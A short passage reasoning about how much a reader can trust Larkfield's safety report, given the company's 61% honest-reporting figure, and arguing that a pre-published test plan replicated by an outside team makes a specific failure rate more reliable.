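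Honest reporting matters most to someone reading Larkfield's safety report, who doesn't need to decide whether the company should exist or whether anyone should work there. Larkfield's figure of 61% for honest reporting is too low for the reader to accept the report's overall verdict without checking. But the figure describes the company's general habits, and a particular result may deserve more confidence. If Larkfield published its test plan in advance and an outside team got the same failure rate with its own prompts, the reader can reasonably rely on that rate.
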